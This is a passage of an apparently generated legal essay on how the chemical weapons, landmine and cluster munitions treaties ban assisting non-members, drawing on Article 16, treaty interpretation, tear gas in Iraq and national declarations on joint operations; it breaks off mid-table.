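# Bans on assisting prohibited weapons activity and joint operations with states outside the treaty: chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and AI red lines

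## The treaties and the problem of allies outside them

Several disarmament treaties forbid their members to help anyone else do what the treaties prohibit. This assistance ban is less well known than the bans on using, making and keeping a weapon. It causes the most trouble inside alliances, because members of these treaties fight alongside, host and trade with states that never joined. Governments and lawyers have argued over it since the late 1990s, mostly about landmines and cluster munitions. An international "red line" on artificial intelligence, meaning a rule against building certain systems or using AI in certain ways, would run into the same problem if some of the states developing those systems stayed outside it.

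In a hypothetical coalition, an officer whose country belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions works in the headquarters cell that keeps aircraft out of the way of artillery. The coalition's largest contributor never joined the convention, and its staff plan to strike an enemy gun battery with rockets carrying cluster munitions. A drone from the officer's country found the battery, and she has to clear the airspace before the rockets are fired. She did not choose the weapon, and nobody asked her opinion of it. If she clears the airspace, has her country broken the convention?

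The case is invented, but its elements are common. Moynihan (2016) observes in *Aiding and Assisting* that states increasingly fight in coalitions. They also lend one another airbases, intelligence and logistics.

### What the treaties ban and who has joined

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Its membership reached 193 in 2018 and includes the United States, Russia and China. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed without ratifying. With so few states outside the convention, the officer would hardly ever work with an ally planning a chemical attack. The convention matters to her mainly because the drafters of the later treaties borrowed its ban on assistance.

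The Ottawa Convention of 1997 imposes similar bans for anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. The United States, Russia and China, whose armies are among the strongest in the world, have never joined. Membership has started to shrink. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted 166 members on 1 December 2025. Five then left and one joined, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty* (2026) gave the total as 162, with 35 states outside. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) gave the same total on 3 December 2026.

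A state that wants to leave must give six months' notice. Human Rights Watch recorded when the five notices of withdrawal from the landmine treaty were submitted, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, listed when they would take effect. The table also includes the one withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty.

| State | Treaty it left | Notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
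| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five states belong to NATO, and all cited the threat from Russia. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Other NATO members that are still in the treaty have troops in these states. Canada leads the allied brigade in Latvia, and Germany has a brigade in Lithuania. A Canadian engineer in Latvia could therefore face the officer's question about a minefield. A few years ago, the Latvian army would have had the same duties under the treaty as the Canadian army.

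The United States, the largest ally, has moved in the same direction. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines. On 2 December 2025, Abramson reports, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's restrictive 2022 policy. The new policy drops geographic limits and lets combatant commanders decide where to lay "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty also bans. Ukraine is a harder case because it is still a member. The treaty doesn't let states leave during an armed conflict, and in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. At their meeting that December, the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. On their view, the allies supplying Ukraine with mines are arming a state that is forbidden to use them.

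The Convention on Cluster Munitions is the newest of the three treaties. The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) agreed its text in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010. The convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional weapon that scatters explosive submunitions, each weighing under 20 kilograms. Many of these fail to explode on landing and go on killing people for years. The definition excludes munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. An officer working with an ally outside the convention would therefore have to know which munition the ally had loaded to know whether the ban applied.

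The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 members and 12 signatories that have yet to ratify, according to its *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026). The newest member is Vanuatu, for which the convention took effect on 1 March 2026. The document describes Lithuania's exit as the first from any multilateral humanitarian treaty that bans an entire class of weapons. It also lists 18 states outside the convention that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. These include Russia, China, India, Israel and five NATO members: the United States, Greece, Poland, Romania and Türkiye (which objects that its production has ceased).

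A state can stay outside the convention without opposing it. China regularly votes for the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, though Human Rights Watch (2026) found evidence that it was still producing cluster munitions. The officer's situation could still arise today. Human Rights Watch reports that between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions, and the United States and Türkiye both disclosed plans to send them to Ukraine. Members have kept the ban on use, with no confirmed use by any of them since the convention's adoption, so the doubts about their conduct concern the help they give non-members.

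### What general international law says about helping

All three treaties forbid members to "assist, encourage or induce" others to do what the treaty prohibits. These bans overlap with a general rule of international law against helping another state do wrong. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, set out that rule in 2001 as Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility. A state that aids or assists another in an internationally wrongful act is responsible for doing so if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice, ruling on the genocide in Bosnia, held that Article 16 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally.

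If the officer does clear the airspace, most of Article 16 fits her case rather well. "Aid or assistance" is a wide term, which Moynihan takes to cover bases, intelligence and logistics. The help need not be indispensable, but there must be a real link between it and the act. The Commission's commentary is inconsistent about how strong that link must be: in one place the contribution must be significant, and in another a minor one is enough. Moynihan prefers "significant", the word the Commission used again in 2011 when it wrote a parallel rule for international organisations. Finding the target probably meets that test. Clearing the airspace may meet it too, if the rockets would not otherwise have been fired.

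The helper's state of mind is more contentious. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary adds that the helper must have meant to facilitate the wrongful act. The United States, commenting on the draft, asked for an explicit and narrow requirement of intent. Critics reply that this would make the rule largely ineffective, because helpers are usually indifferent to what the other state does. Moynihan offers a compromise that seems sensible, under which intent is required but a state has it if it knows, or is virtually certain, that its help will serve an unlawful act. Merely foreseeing the possibility is probably not enough. The officer has read the strike plan, so she does much more than foresee a possibility. Her acts are legally those of her country, so her knowledge is too.

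The difficulty lies in condition (b) and the words before it. Her country may not use cluster munitions, so the strike would be wrongful if her country carried it out. Read literally, condition (b) requires nothing more, so it is met even though the treaty binds only the helper.

Some lawyers disagree. Condition (b) exists to protect helpers, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and a state should not be responsible for helping another break a promise that the helper never made. They argue that it would be odd to use that protection as a basis for liability, and they would require both states to owe the same obligation. Under a middle position, the two obligations may come from different sources, such as a treaty for one state and custom for the other, as long as both forbid the same conduct. On either of these stricter readings, a treaty that binds only the officer's country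 does not meet the condition.

The wording better supports the literal reading, but her ally's strike falls outside Article 16 anyway. The two conditions apply only where the state receiving help has itself committed an "internationally wrongful act". The International Law Commission (2001) says the whole chapter deals with conduct by another state that is "not in conformity with an international obligation of the latter". The ally made no promise about cluster munitions. If it aims at a gun battery in open country and respects the ordinary laws of war, it breaches no obligation, so the officer is not assisting a wrongful act.

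The answer could change if the battery stood in the middle of a crowded town. The strike might well be indiscriminate, which the laws of war forbid to every state. If so, the ally would be acting wrongfully, condition (b) would hold on any of the readings, and the officer's country could be responsible even without the convention. Chemical weapons are a clearer case, because custom forbids all states to use them in war. A state that knowingly helped a non-member to gas its enemies would therefore fall under Article 16. General law has far fewer rules on the other activities these treaties prohibit, so a non-member that manufactures cluster munitions or stockpiles landmines does not, as a rule, commit a wrong.

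### What a ban reaching "anyone" adds

The drafters closed the gap by judging the ally's conduct against the rules that bind members. A member of the cluster munitions convention may not assist "anyone to engage in any activity prohibited to a State Party". It therefore must not assist a strike that the convention would bar a member from carrying out, even if the strike is lawful for the ally.

Lawyers describe the difference in terms of primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out states' obligations, and secondary rules, such as Article 16, determine who is responsible when a state breaks a primary rule. Responsibility under Article 16 therefore depends on another state's wrongful act. The assistance ban is a primary rule, so a member that breaks it commits a wrong of its own, whether or not the state it helped also broke the law.

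The treaty ban also covers more recipients and more kinds of help. Article 16 concerns help to "another State", whereas the treaties' "anyone" includes companies, armed groups and private persons. Moynihan points out that Article 16 does not cover mere encouragement or moral support; the treaties expressly ban encouragement. So if the officer had said only that cluster rockets would be a good choice for the job, Article 16 would not have covered her remark even if the strike had been illegal, but the convention might have.

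This breadth leaves the ban's limits unclear. After decades of drafting, Article 16 has at least rough thresholds for how much help counts and how much the helper must know. The cluster munitions convention defines "transfer", "mine" and even "self-deactivating", but not "assist". Its ban on assistance doesn't mention knowledge or intent, or set a minimum contribution. It could be read so broadly that any member fighting beside the United States is in permanent breach, or so narrowly that only handing over the shells would count. Governments have taken positions across much of that range.

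### How international law reads a treaty

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contain the rules for settling such disputes. The International Court of Justice treats these rules as customary international law, so they apply even to states that never joined the Convention, such as France.

Under the main rule, in Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context is the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes, and any side agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. It can also include a document that only some of them made, if the others accepted it as related to the treaty. The interpreter considers these elements together, and none automatically takes priority. For the officer, the ordinary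 meaning of "assist" suggests a broad ban, as does the preamble's aim of ending the suffering from cluster munitions "for all time". But the context includes Article 21, on military cooperation with non-members, and governments disagree about how it affects the ban.

Under Article 31, later agreements among the parties about what the treaty means also count, as does their later practice if it shows that they agree. That condition is important here because many governments have announced how they understand the assistance ban, often in an interpretive declaration, a statement that a state makes on signing or ratifying. When these statements conflict, they do not establish an agreement. They are evidence of how those states see their own duties, but do not by themselves fix the treaty's meaning for the other parties.

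An interpreter must also take account of other rules of international law that apply between the parties, and this can make Article 16 relevant again. A government that wants a narrow ban can argue that "assist" in a weapons treaty should carry the same thresholds as in general international law, so that trivial or unwitting help does not count. The argument has some force on knowledge and the size of the contribution. It cannot sensibly restore the requirement that the ally itself act unlawfully, because the phrase "any activity prohibited to a State Party" replaces that requirement.

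Article 32 covers supplementary means of interpretation, chiefly the negotiating record and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. An interpreter may always use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. A delegate's remark in Dublin in 2008 that the ban would not stop allies from working together therefore cannot override clear words. Anyone who wants to use the remark to determine the meaning must first show that the words are unclear, or that reading them literally would be absurd, for instance because it would force the officer's country out of its alliance.

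## What "assist, encourage or induce" covers, and the test of the chemical weapons ban

The three treaties ban assistance in almost identical words. Under Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member undertakes never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone to engage in any activity" that the convention prohibits for its members. Article 1(1)(c) of the Ottawa Convention has the same wording, and Article 1(1)(c) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions omits only "in any way". None of the treaties defines the three verbs.

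### Where the wording came from

Negotiators had been using the formula "assist, encourage or induce" for decades. Corsi and Rogers (2008) trace it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance*, a memorandum urging the delegates in Dublin to keep the ban intact. The table summarises the clauses they quote, along with the final cluster munitions text.

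| Treaty | Whom members may not help | With what | "In any way"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (this clause binds only nuclear-weapon states) | Any state without nuclear weapons | Making, acquiring or controlling nuclear explosives | Yes |
| Seabed Arms Control Treaty, 1971 | Any state, group of states or international organisation | Activities contrary to the treaty's main ban | No |
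| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Any state, group of states or international organisation | Making or acquiring biological weapons | Yes |
| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Any state, group of states or international organisation | Activities contrary to the treaty's main ban | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Anyone | Any activity the treaty prohibits to members | Yes |
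| Ottawa Convention, 1997 | Anyone | Any activity the treaty prohibits to members | Yes |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Anyone | Any activity the treaty prohibits to members | No |

The assistance clause in the Biological Weapons Convention is much narrower than those in later treaties. It covers help to states and international organisations but not to private laboratories, and it mentions making and acquiring the weapons but not using them. The chemical weapons negotiators widened both the range of recipients and the range of activities covered.

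Corsi and Rogers found the clause in drafts of the Chemical Weapons Convention from as early as 1986, but found no sign that any government disputed it. A leading commentary on the convention, by Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, mentions it only once. The clause received more attention in the landmine negotiations. It first appeared in the second draft of the Ottawa text, in March 1997, and some governments proposed changes because they were worried about joint operations. The conference rejected the changes and adopted the clause without defining it.

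The phrase "in any way" was still in the draft cluster munitions treaty in May 2007 but was gone by December. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quotes Bangladesh, in a briefing note on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, as telling negotiators that these words in particular gave the assistance ban its broad sense. If Bangladesh was right, the cluster munitions ban might be narrower than the bans in the chemical weapons and landmine treaties.

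The deletion probably makes little difference. None of the three treaties limits the word "assist", and a ban on assisting naturally covers every way of assisting. A government that wants a narrow reading can cite the missing words, but it would need a stronger argument.

### Who may not receive help, and with what

Human Rights Watch's *Staying True to the Ban on Cluster Munitions* points out that the ban on helping "anyone" also covers help to fellow members. The chemical weapons dispute was about help between members, although most of the argument has been about allies outside the treaties.

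The main acts are those the treaty prohibits its members from doing. In the chemical treaty these include "military preparations" to use chemical weapons, so a member that trained a foreign army to fire chemical shells would be assisting a prohibited activity even if the army never fired one. The cluster munitions treaty has no separate ban on preparations, so if the officer in the coalition headquarters clears the airspace for a rocket strike and her ally then calls it off, she has arguably not assisted any use.

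Before the Dublin conference, Japan proposed narrowing the cluster munitions clause so that it banned only assistance with developing, producing or obtaining the weapons. Australia, France, Germany, Britain and four other states supported the proposal, according to Corsi and Rogers. It would have let treaty members help an ally to use cluster munitions. The adopted text kept the words "any activity", so it would be hard to argue that the drafters meant to exclude help with using the weapons.

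Helping a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions do something the treaty permits is not prohibited assistance. Members may keep the minimum number of cluster munitions needed for clearance training and for developing countermeasures, and they may transfer cluster munitions to another member for destruction.

Read literally, the list of prohibited activities also includes assisting, because the treaty prohibits members from doing that too. The ban would then cover anyone who helps a helper, such as the technician who keeps the officer's computer running, and whoever trained the technician. Nobody seems to want this result, and avoiding it requires a test of how closely the help must be connected to the weapon.

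### How close the help must be

It is widely agreed that the help must at least have a causal link, or nexus, to the prohibited activity, and the ICRC describes this as understood. For landmines, Corsi and Rogers cite a commentary by the lawyer Stuart Maslen, who ties this link to particular operations. In his view, a member may give general logistical support to an army that sometimes lays mines, but may not support a specific operation in which it lays them. Treating a soldier injured while laying mines is also acceptable, because it doesn't contribute to the mine-laying.

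Human Rights Watch defines assistance much more broadly, as "any act or omission that proximately contributes" to someone's engaging in a prohibited activity. This includes direct help, which is a link in a chain of events leading straight to the prohibited act, and indirect help, which is further removed but still facilitates the chain. The definition also covers active and passive help. A state helps passively when it gives up responsibility for something under its control and so allows others to go ahead.

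The officer's country could provide all of these. Giving the ally the coordinates of the enemy gun battery so that it can aim its rockets would be direct and active help. Refuelling the lorries that bring the rockets forward would be active but indirect. Running the airfield where the rockets arrive and choosing not to ask about the cargo would be passive.

The first argument for this broad reading is that the drafters put no qualifier before "assist" and wrote that members must "never under any circumstances" do it. Human Rights Watch adds that members promised to end the suffering that cluster munitions cause, and that providing every form of help short of firing the weapons would defeat that aim. It also notes that many members of the Ottawa Convention on landmines have ruled out planning, training and transport for mine use while continuing to serve alongside armies that keep mines.

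The definition depends heavily on the word "proximately". Common-law lawyers call a cause "proximate" when it is close enough to a harm for the law to attach liability to it, but they have never agreed on a simple measure of closeness. The inclusion of omissions is also open to doubt, since to "assist" someone ordinarily means to do something. A guard who leaves a gate unlocked may well be helping the burglar, but only because locking the gate was his job. Similarly, the case against a state that stands by depends mostly on what it had a duty to control.

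Eight members of the mine treaty have said that it prohibits only "direct" or "active" assistance. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic, New Zealand, Sweden, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Australia's version, the narrowest that Human Rights Watch quotes, covers only "actual and direct physical participation" in a banned activity.

A narrower test is meant to protect individual soldiers. A logistics sergeant in a multinational force can't follow every litre of fuel to its final use, and a vague ban could expose her to prosecution at home for doing an ordinary job. That concern is fair, but Australia's definition overcorrects for it. Someone who physically takes part in laying a mine is usually using it, which the treaty already bans, so the definition leaves the ban on assistance with almost no effect of its own. Interpreters try to avoid such readings.

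"Direct" and "active" also set quite different limits. Banning only active help exempts cases where a government ignores prohibited activity, while banning only direct help may exempt most of the supply chain, which is a far bigger concession. In practice, the labels are a poor guide to policy. Britain is one of the eight, yet in 2003 it called its own interpretation of assistance broad, and Australia has refused to take part in planning mine use.

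American military lawyers faced the officer's problem in Afghanistan and Iraq. *Legal Lessons Learned from Afghanistan and Iraq*, a 2004 handbook from the US Army's Center for Law and Military Operations (CLAMO), includes in its passage on landmines a report from Major Dean Whitford, who had been the legal adviser to a special operations task force. US special forces were working with British and Australian ones, and a coalition officer might be the fires coordinator on duty. The Americans therefore set guidelines in advance that classed "calling fires" as use and "clearing fires" as a safety function.

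Under that distinction, the officer who clears the airspace may do her job, because she is keeping aircraft out of the rockets' path and would do the same for any other munition. Under the Human Rights Watch definition, her work is probably prohibited, because the ally won't fire until she has finished. The safety argument is strong if the ally would fire anyway and she is only warning pilots. It is much weaker if the ally needs her clearance to launch, since protecting the pilots then also enables the strike. Whitford was reporting a practical arrangement between allies, which is weak evidence of what the treaty means.

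Calling for fire is a less clear case than the guidelines suggest. Virgil Wiebe, a co-author of the Oxford commentary on the cluster munitions treaty, read from it to Canadian legislators, according to openparliament.ca. Under the commentary's reading, a member's troops could call in an ally's strike without a guarantee that the ally won't use cluster munitions, and would avoid criminal penalties as long as they had no effective control over the tactical decisions that followed. That view relies on Article 21, a provision the mine and chemical treaties lack, but the reasoning is useful more generally. A soldier under fire who asks an ally for help and leaves it the choice of weapon has contributed less to the use of cluster munitions than one who asks for them by name.

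### What the helper must know

The chemical, mine and cluster munitions clauses don't mention knowledge or intent, and neither does Human Rights Watch's definition. Taken literally, that definition would put a country in breach if its tanker crew refuelled an allied jet without knowing the jet was carrying cluster bombs. That seems too harsh, and governments that favour a broad ban have generally avoided going that far. Mexico, for instance, wrote that members may not provide assistance "deliberately". Human Rights Watch's own list of conduct that many mine treaty members reject includes "knowingly" deriving military benefit from an ally's mines.

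Ireland's cluster munitions law protects people in joint operations from prosecution. In a March 2009 statement on the new law, the government said this protection was meant to cover help that was "unintended or inadvertent", or only remotely connected to the prohibited act. It added that any deliberate assistance would conflict with a member's duty under the convention to discourage others from using the weapons.

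"Deliberate" could describe the officer's act or her wish to see the prohibited weapon used. She clears the airspace deliberately, but she may not care whether the ally uses cluster rockets or ordinary shells, so long as someone destroys the guns. A ban that covered only people who want the prohibited weapon itself to be used would miss nearly everyone in a headquarters. Moynihan's compromise for Article 16, under which knowledge or virtual certainty is enough, would work better. It would cover the officer but not a tanker crew with only a vague suspicion.

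But the crew's ignorance doesn't necessarily clear their country, because the treaty binds the state, while a criminal court would ask what the individual knew. If a liaison officer from the same country had seen the jet's loading plan, the state arguably knew what its crew did not. Under a test of actual knowledge, a government could also benefit from deliberately keeping its staff uninformed. So a law like Ireland's can properly protect a soldier from prosecution without settling whether the state has complied with the treaty.

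### What "encourage" and "induce" add

Human Rights Watch observes that governments usually discuss "assist" and often ignore "encourage" and "induce". Those two verbs extend the ban beyond helping to carry out an act to influencing the decision to carry it out. An officer who recommends cluster rockets to an ally is encouraging their use, even if she goes off duty before the strike. Her government would be inducing the ally to use them if it offered money or access to a base in return.

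A request probably counts as encouraging, inducing or both. Canada has told its forces that they may not ask others, even indirectly, to use anti-personnel mines. According to Corsi and Rogers, Sweden holds that taking part in a joint operation with a non-member is not in itself encouragement. This must be right, because otherwise the ban would prohibit most coalitions.

It is harder to say whether the ban covers encouragement that has no effect, and the wording does not settle it. The causal link that the ICRC describes applies to all three verbs, so advice that an ally ignored would not count. "Induce" does imply that the act took place, but in ordinary usage a person can encourage someone who then does nothing. If a treaty is meant to stigmatise a weapon, there is also some reason to forbid members from recommending it, whether or not anyone listens.

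### Tear gas in Iraq

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on joint operations. Its ban on assistance became a practical issue in the 2003 Iraq war for a coalition whose main partners were all members of the convention. The partners disagreed about whether the convention prohibited what the United States was planning.

The plans concerned riot control agents, such as CS tear gas and pepper spray, which briefly irritate or disable people. Members may use them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, but not "as a method of warfare", which the convention does not define.

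American policy dated from 1975, when President Gerald Ford issued Executive Order 11850. The order, which Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020) reproduces, bars US forces from using riot control agents in war unless the president approves in advance. It accepts their use only in "defensive military modes to save lives". Arms Control Association's *Military Authorized to Use Riot Control Agents in Iraq* lists the four situations that the order gives as examples:

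- controlling rioting prisoners of war and similar disturbances in areas under direct US control
- responding to enemies who use civilians to mask or screen an attack
- rescue missions
- protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitaries

Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, thought even these terms were too restrictive. He told a congressional committee on 5 February 2003 that in many situations US troops could shoot and kill someone but could not use tear gas without a presidential waiver. The Arms Control Association quotes him as calling the restrictions a "straitjacket". One of his examples was enemy troops firing from a cave that also held women and children.

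President George W. Bush authorised the agents. A Pentagon spokesman confirmed on 23 April 2003 that US troops in Iraq could use them in specific circumstances, such as controlling rioting civilians. Two weeks earlier, W. Hays Parks, an army lawyer, had explained that the president could delegate the decision to the regional commander. CLAMO also records that CS gas was approved for the operation.

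The Pentagon argued that defensive use to save lives is not a method of warfare. This argument has some force, because the convention itself distinguishes between uses of the same chemical by their purpose. A guard who breaks up a prison riot with tear gas is doing what police do. The argument is much harder to apply to the cave, because gassing enemy soldiers out of a position to capture or kill them looks like an ordinary way of fighting. American troops had used CS that way in Vietnam before Ford's order. Legal experts cited by Crimes of War (2003) thought any use during a military engagement would be unlawful.

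Britain's position is harder to establish than later accounts suggest. Lean and Carrell (2003), in *US prepares to use toxic gases in Iraq*, reported on 2 March that the Ministry of Defence had warned Washington that British troops would neither take part in operations that used riot control agents nor carry the agents to the battlefield. CLAMO described the British position in much the same terms in 2004, and Corsi and Rogers repeated the description in 2008. Some British MPs also took it to be settled policy. A motion put down on 13 March, UK Parliament's *Use Of Toxic Gas In Military Action Against Iraq* (2003), refers to the ban on taking part as the policy of the United Kingdom.

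Ministers said less in public. CLAMO's source for the British position is a press briefing on 27 March, where the defence secretary, Geoffrey Hoon, said that Britain would not use riot control agents in any military operation or on any battlefield. His statement covered Britain's own use but not help to an ally. On 13 March the MP Lynne Jones had asked directly about joint operations with countries that use the agents. The defence minister Adam Ingram replied that British forces would comply with the convention and that the government expected other members to do the same, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament. Another MP asked the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, to confirm that British troops would stay out of such operations. Jones quotes Straw as replying that he thought the question was about CS spray, "which our own police use".

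The official record therefore shows that British forces would not use riot control agents in battle. The evidence that Britain also refused to join or supply American operations comes from a newspaper report and American military lawyers. It may well be accurate. CLAMO notes that Britain's detailed position on assistance with landmines was classified, and its position on tear gas could have been too. But Ingram was asked directly in Parliament and did not mention a refusal. On 3 April a Foreign Office minister, Mike O'Brien, said he had made no representations to the United States about deploying CS gas and pepper spray in the Gulf (Hansard, 2003). He was answering only for the Foreign Office, so this doesn't rule out a warning from the Ministry of Defence.

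The British reading of the convention may also have been less strict than the total ban on riot control agents in armed conflict that CLAMO described. According to Hansard (2003), O'Brien told Parliament in February that the ban on using them as a method of warfare "applies in any armed conflict". That leaves room for wartime uses that are not methods of warfare. In November Ingram said that British forces would carry such agents abroad for two purposes, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. He added, in Hansard (2003), that troops had taken CS or a similar irritant to Bosnia in 1997 and to Kosovo in 1999 for law enforcement. Britain and the United States might therefore have agreed about a riot in a prison camp, but they would have disagreed about the cave and probably about firing tear gas at attackers hiding behind civilians.

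Australia, the third partner, was closer to the American view. CLAMO quotes an Australian air force manual, due to appear in 2004, that allows riot control agents in armed conflict if the head of the armed forces approves. Its examples include controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing downed aircrew and protecting convoys. So Britain was fighting beside two allies that had joined the same convention but interpreted it more permissively.

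An invented case shows the effect on the assistance ban. Suppose a British driver had taken CS grenades to an American unit that was about to clear Rumsfeld's cave, and knew what they were for. His help would have been active, knowing and, on most definitions, direct. Even so, if the Pentagon was right about defensive use, Britain would not have broken the convention, because the driver had helped with something any member may do. If the Pentagon's critics were right, the United States had violated the convention and Britain had assisted the violation. Britain would then probably have been responsible under Article 16 too, because both states had made the same promise.

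A ban on assisting an act can be no clearer than the definition of the act itself. Better definitions of "assist", or an agreed test of knowledge, would not have helped the driver, because the uncertainty was about whether the act at the cave was prohibited. A clause like Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty would not have helped either, since it deals with cooperation with non-members and the United States was a member of the chemical weapons ban. Britain could announce limits on its own forces' conduct without American agreement, which gave its soldiers clearer instructions, but the two governments still disagreed about the law.

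The United States later wrote its interpretation into law. A provision that Congress passed for the 2006 fiscal year declares that riot control agents are not chemical weapons, and that the president may authorise their use in war in defensive modes to save lives. At a hearing in September 2006, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy and Practice with Respect to the Use of Riot Control* (2008), the provision's sponsor, Senator John Ensign, spoke of an "apparent lack of use" by troops in Iraq and Afghanistan and complained that, in practice, they could not use tear gas on the battlefield at all. Most of the hearing was closed, and the limited public record contains no case in which British forces had to decide whether to help.

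In 2005, employees of Blackwater, a private security company, dropped a canister of CS gas over a checkpoint in Baghdad, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Army Manual Describes Doctrine on Riot Control Agents*. The ban on assisting "anyone" covers help to a company, so a treaty member that had knowingly supplied the canister might have broken it. That would depend on whether gassing a checkpoint in a city at war is closer to policing or to fighting.

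## Joint operations under the landmine and nuclear bans, which have no special clause

The Ottawa Convention forbids members to help anyone use landmines, but it has no clause on fighting beside an army that uses them. Members with such allies had to decide for themselves what the treaty allowed. A few stated their positions in declarations when they ratified, and many more did so over the next decade in military orders, letters to campaigners and speeches at treaty meetings.

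### "Mere participation"

Canada ratified the landmine treaty on the day it opened for signature, in December 1997, and attached an "understanding" about joint operations with non-members that do what the treaty prohibits. Canada holds that the "mere participation" of its forces in such operations "would not, by itself," amount to assistance, encouragement or inducement. The text is in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the official list of parties and declarations. Britain's 1998 declaration applies the same formula to participation in "the planning or execution" of operations. The Czech Republic, Poland, and Serbia and Montenegro later used almost the same words as Britain.

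The words "by itself" mean that a state does not break the treaty just by belonging to a coalition in which someone else lays mines. What a soldier does inside the coalition may still be unlawful, so the declaration leaves the harder cases open. Britain's reference to planning is less clear. It covers an officer who helps to plan an advance, even if an ally means to protect one flank with mines. It could also cover an officer who decides where those mines should go, although that officer has planned the use of mines.

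Australia went much further in 1999. It too declared that taking part in joint operations would not by itself violate the treaty, but it then defined the treaty's verbs one by one:

- To "use" mines is to put them physically in place, and does not include "receiving an indirect or incidental benefit" from someone else's.
- To "assist" is "actual and direct physical participation" in a prohibited activity, and does not include guarding a non-member's personnel while they carry it out.
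- To "encourage" is actually to request the activity.
- To "induce" is to offer threats or incentives for it.

Under these definitions, an Australian platoon could hold off the enemy while American engineers laid a minefield behind it. New Zealand, which regularly deploys with Australia, would not let its soldiers do the same. It also limits the ban to "active" assistance, but it told other members in 2003 that providing cover for troops laying mines would be active assistance.

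The convention forbids reservations, which are statements that exclude or change a duty for the state making them. A declaration can therefore only explain how a member interprets the text. Canada's declaration does only that. Australia's exemption for guards is harder to defend, because guarding engineers while they work is help in any ordinary sense of the word. If the exemption rests on a wrong reading of "assist", Australia's declaration could not create it.

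Some members rejected even the modest version. Brazil argued that the treaty "clearly bans" joint operations with non-members that may involve mine use, and that an operation is unlawful if the ally's mines directly benefit the member's forces. Switzerland supported that view in 2003. Sweden thought that joining a mission in which a partner used mines could violate the spirit of the treaty unless Sweden had done everything to counteract their use. According to Human Rights Watch's *Joint Operations* (2002), the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition of charities behind the treaty, called the legality of such operations "an open question".

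By the end of the decade the argument had narrowed. Human Rights Watch's *The Prohibition on Assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)* (2009) reports that many members accepted "mere participation" in joint operations as lawful, and treats the issue as arising only when an ally may use mines. Governments had also become much more specific about what their soldiers could not do.

### The list of forbidden conduct

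Canada's military chief issued orders on joint operations in 1998, before the landmine treaty was in force. Canadian forces could join operations with non-members, but could not use mines or ask others to, even indirectly. Canada would not agree to rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force) or operational plans that allowed the combined force to use mines. Canadians on a multinational staff could help plan operations but not the use of mines, and no force under Canadian command could use them. Canadians serving under foreign commanders faced criminal prosecution at home if they took part in mine use.

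Under these orders, a Canadian engineer with the allied brigade in Latvia couldn't lay mines across a road or suggest that the Latvians do it. Because Canada leads the brigade, the combined force couldn't lay them either. But the orders accept that a non-member may use mines "for their own national purposes", and Latvia has left the treaty, so its army could mine the road under national command. The engineer's unit would then have a minefield in front of it that it had not asked for but would probably welcome. The orders, as Canada described them to other members in 2001, did not mention that situation.

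Britain's position is the more useful one for soldiers, because it addresses benefit as well. The United Kingdom (2003) told a treaty meeting that it considered these activities unacceptable:

- planning with others for the use of mines
- training others to use them
- agreeing to rules of engagement that permit their use
- agreeing to operational plans that permit their use in combined operations
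- asking non-members to use them
- providing security or transport for them
- accepting orders that amount to assistance in their use

British forces also "should not seek to derive direct military benefits" from mines deployed in combined operations. The government added that it could not always rule out in advance a benefit from an unplanned act. The list settles the doubt about Britain's declaration. A British officer may plan an advance but may not plan the use of mines on its flank. In February 2004 the Ministry of Defence stood by both the declaration and the list, but added that any interpretation would take account of battlefield realities at the time, which gives commanders a good deal of discretion.

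Human Rights Watch compiled such statements and, in its 2009 fact sheet, described a "general, albeit informal" understanding among members. The table shows the main items of that understanding alongside the national positions that the fact sheet quotes or lists.

| Conduct | Some members that ruled it out | Members that allow part of it |
|---|---|---|
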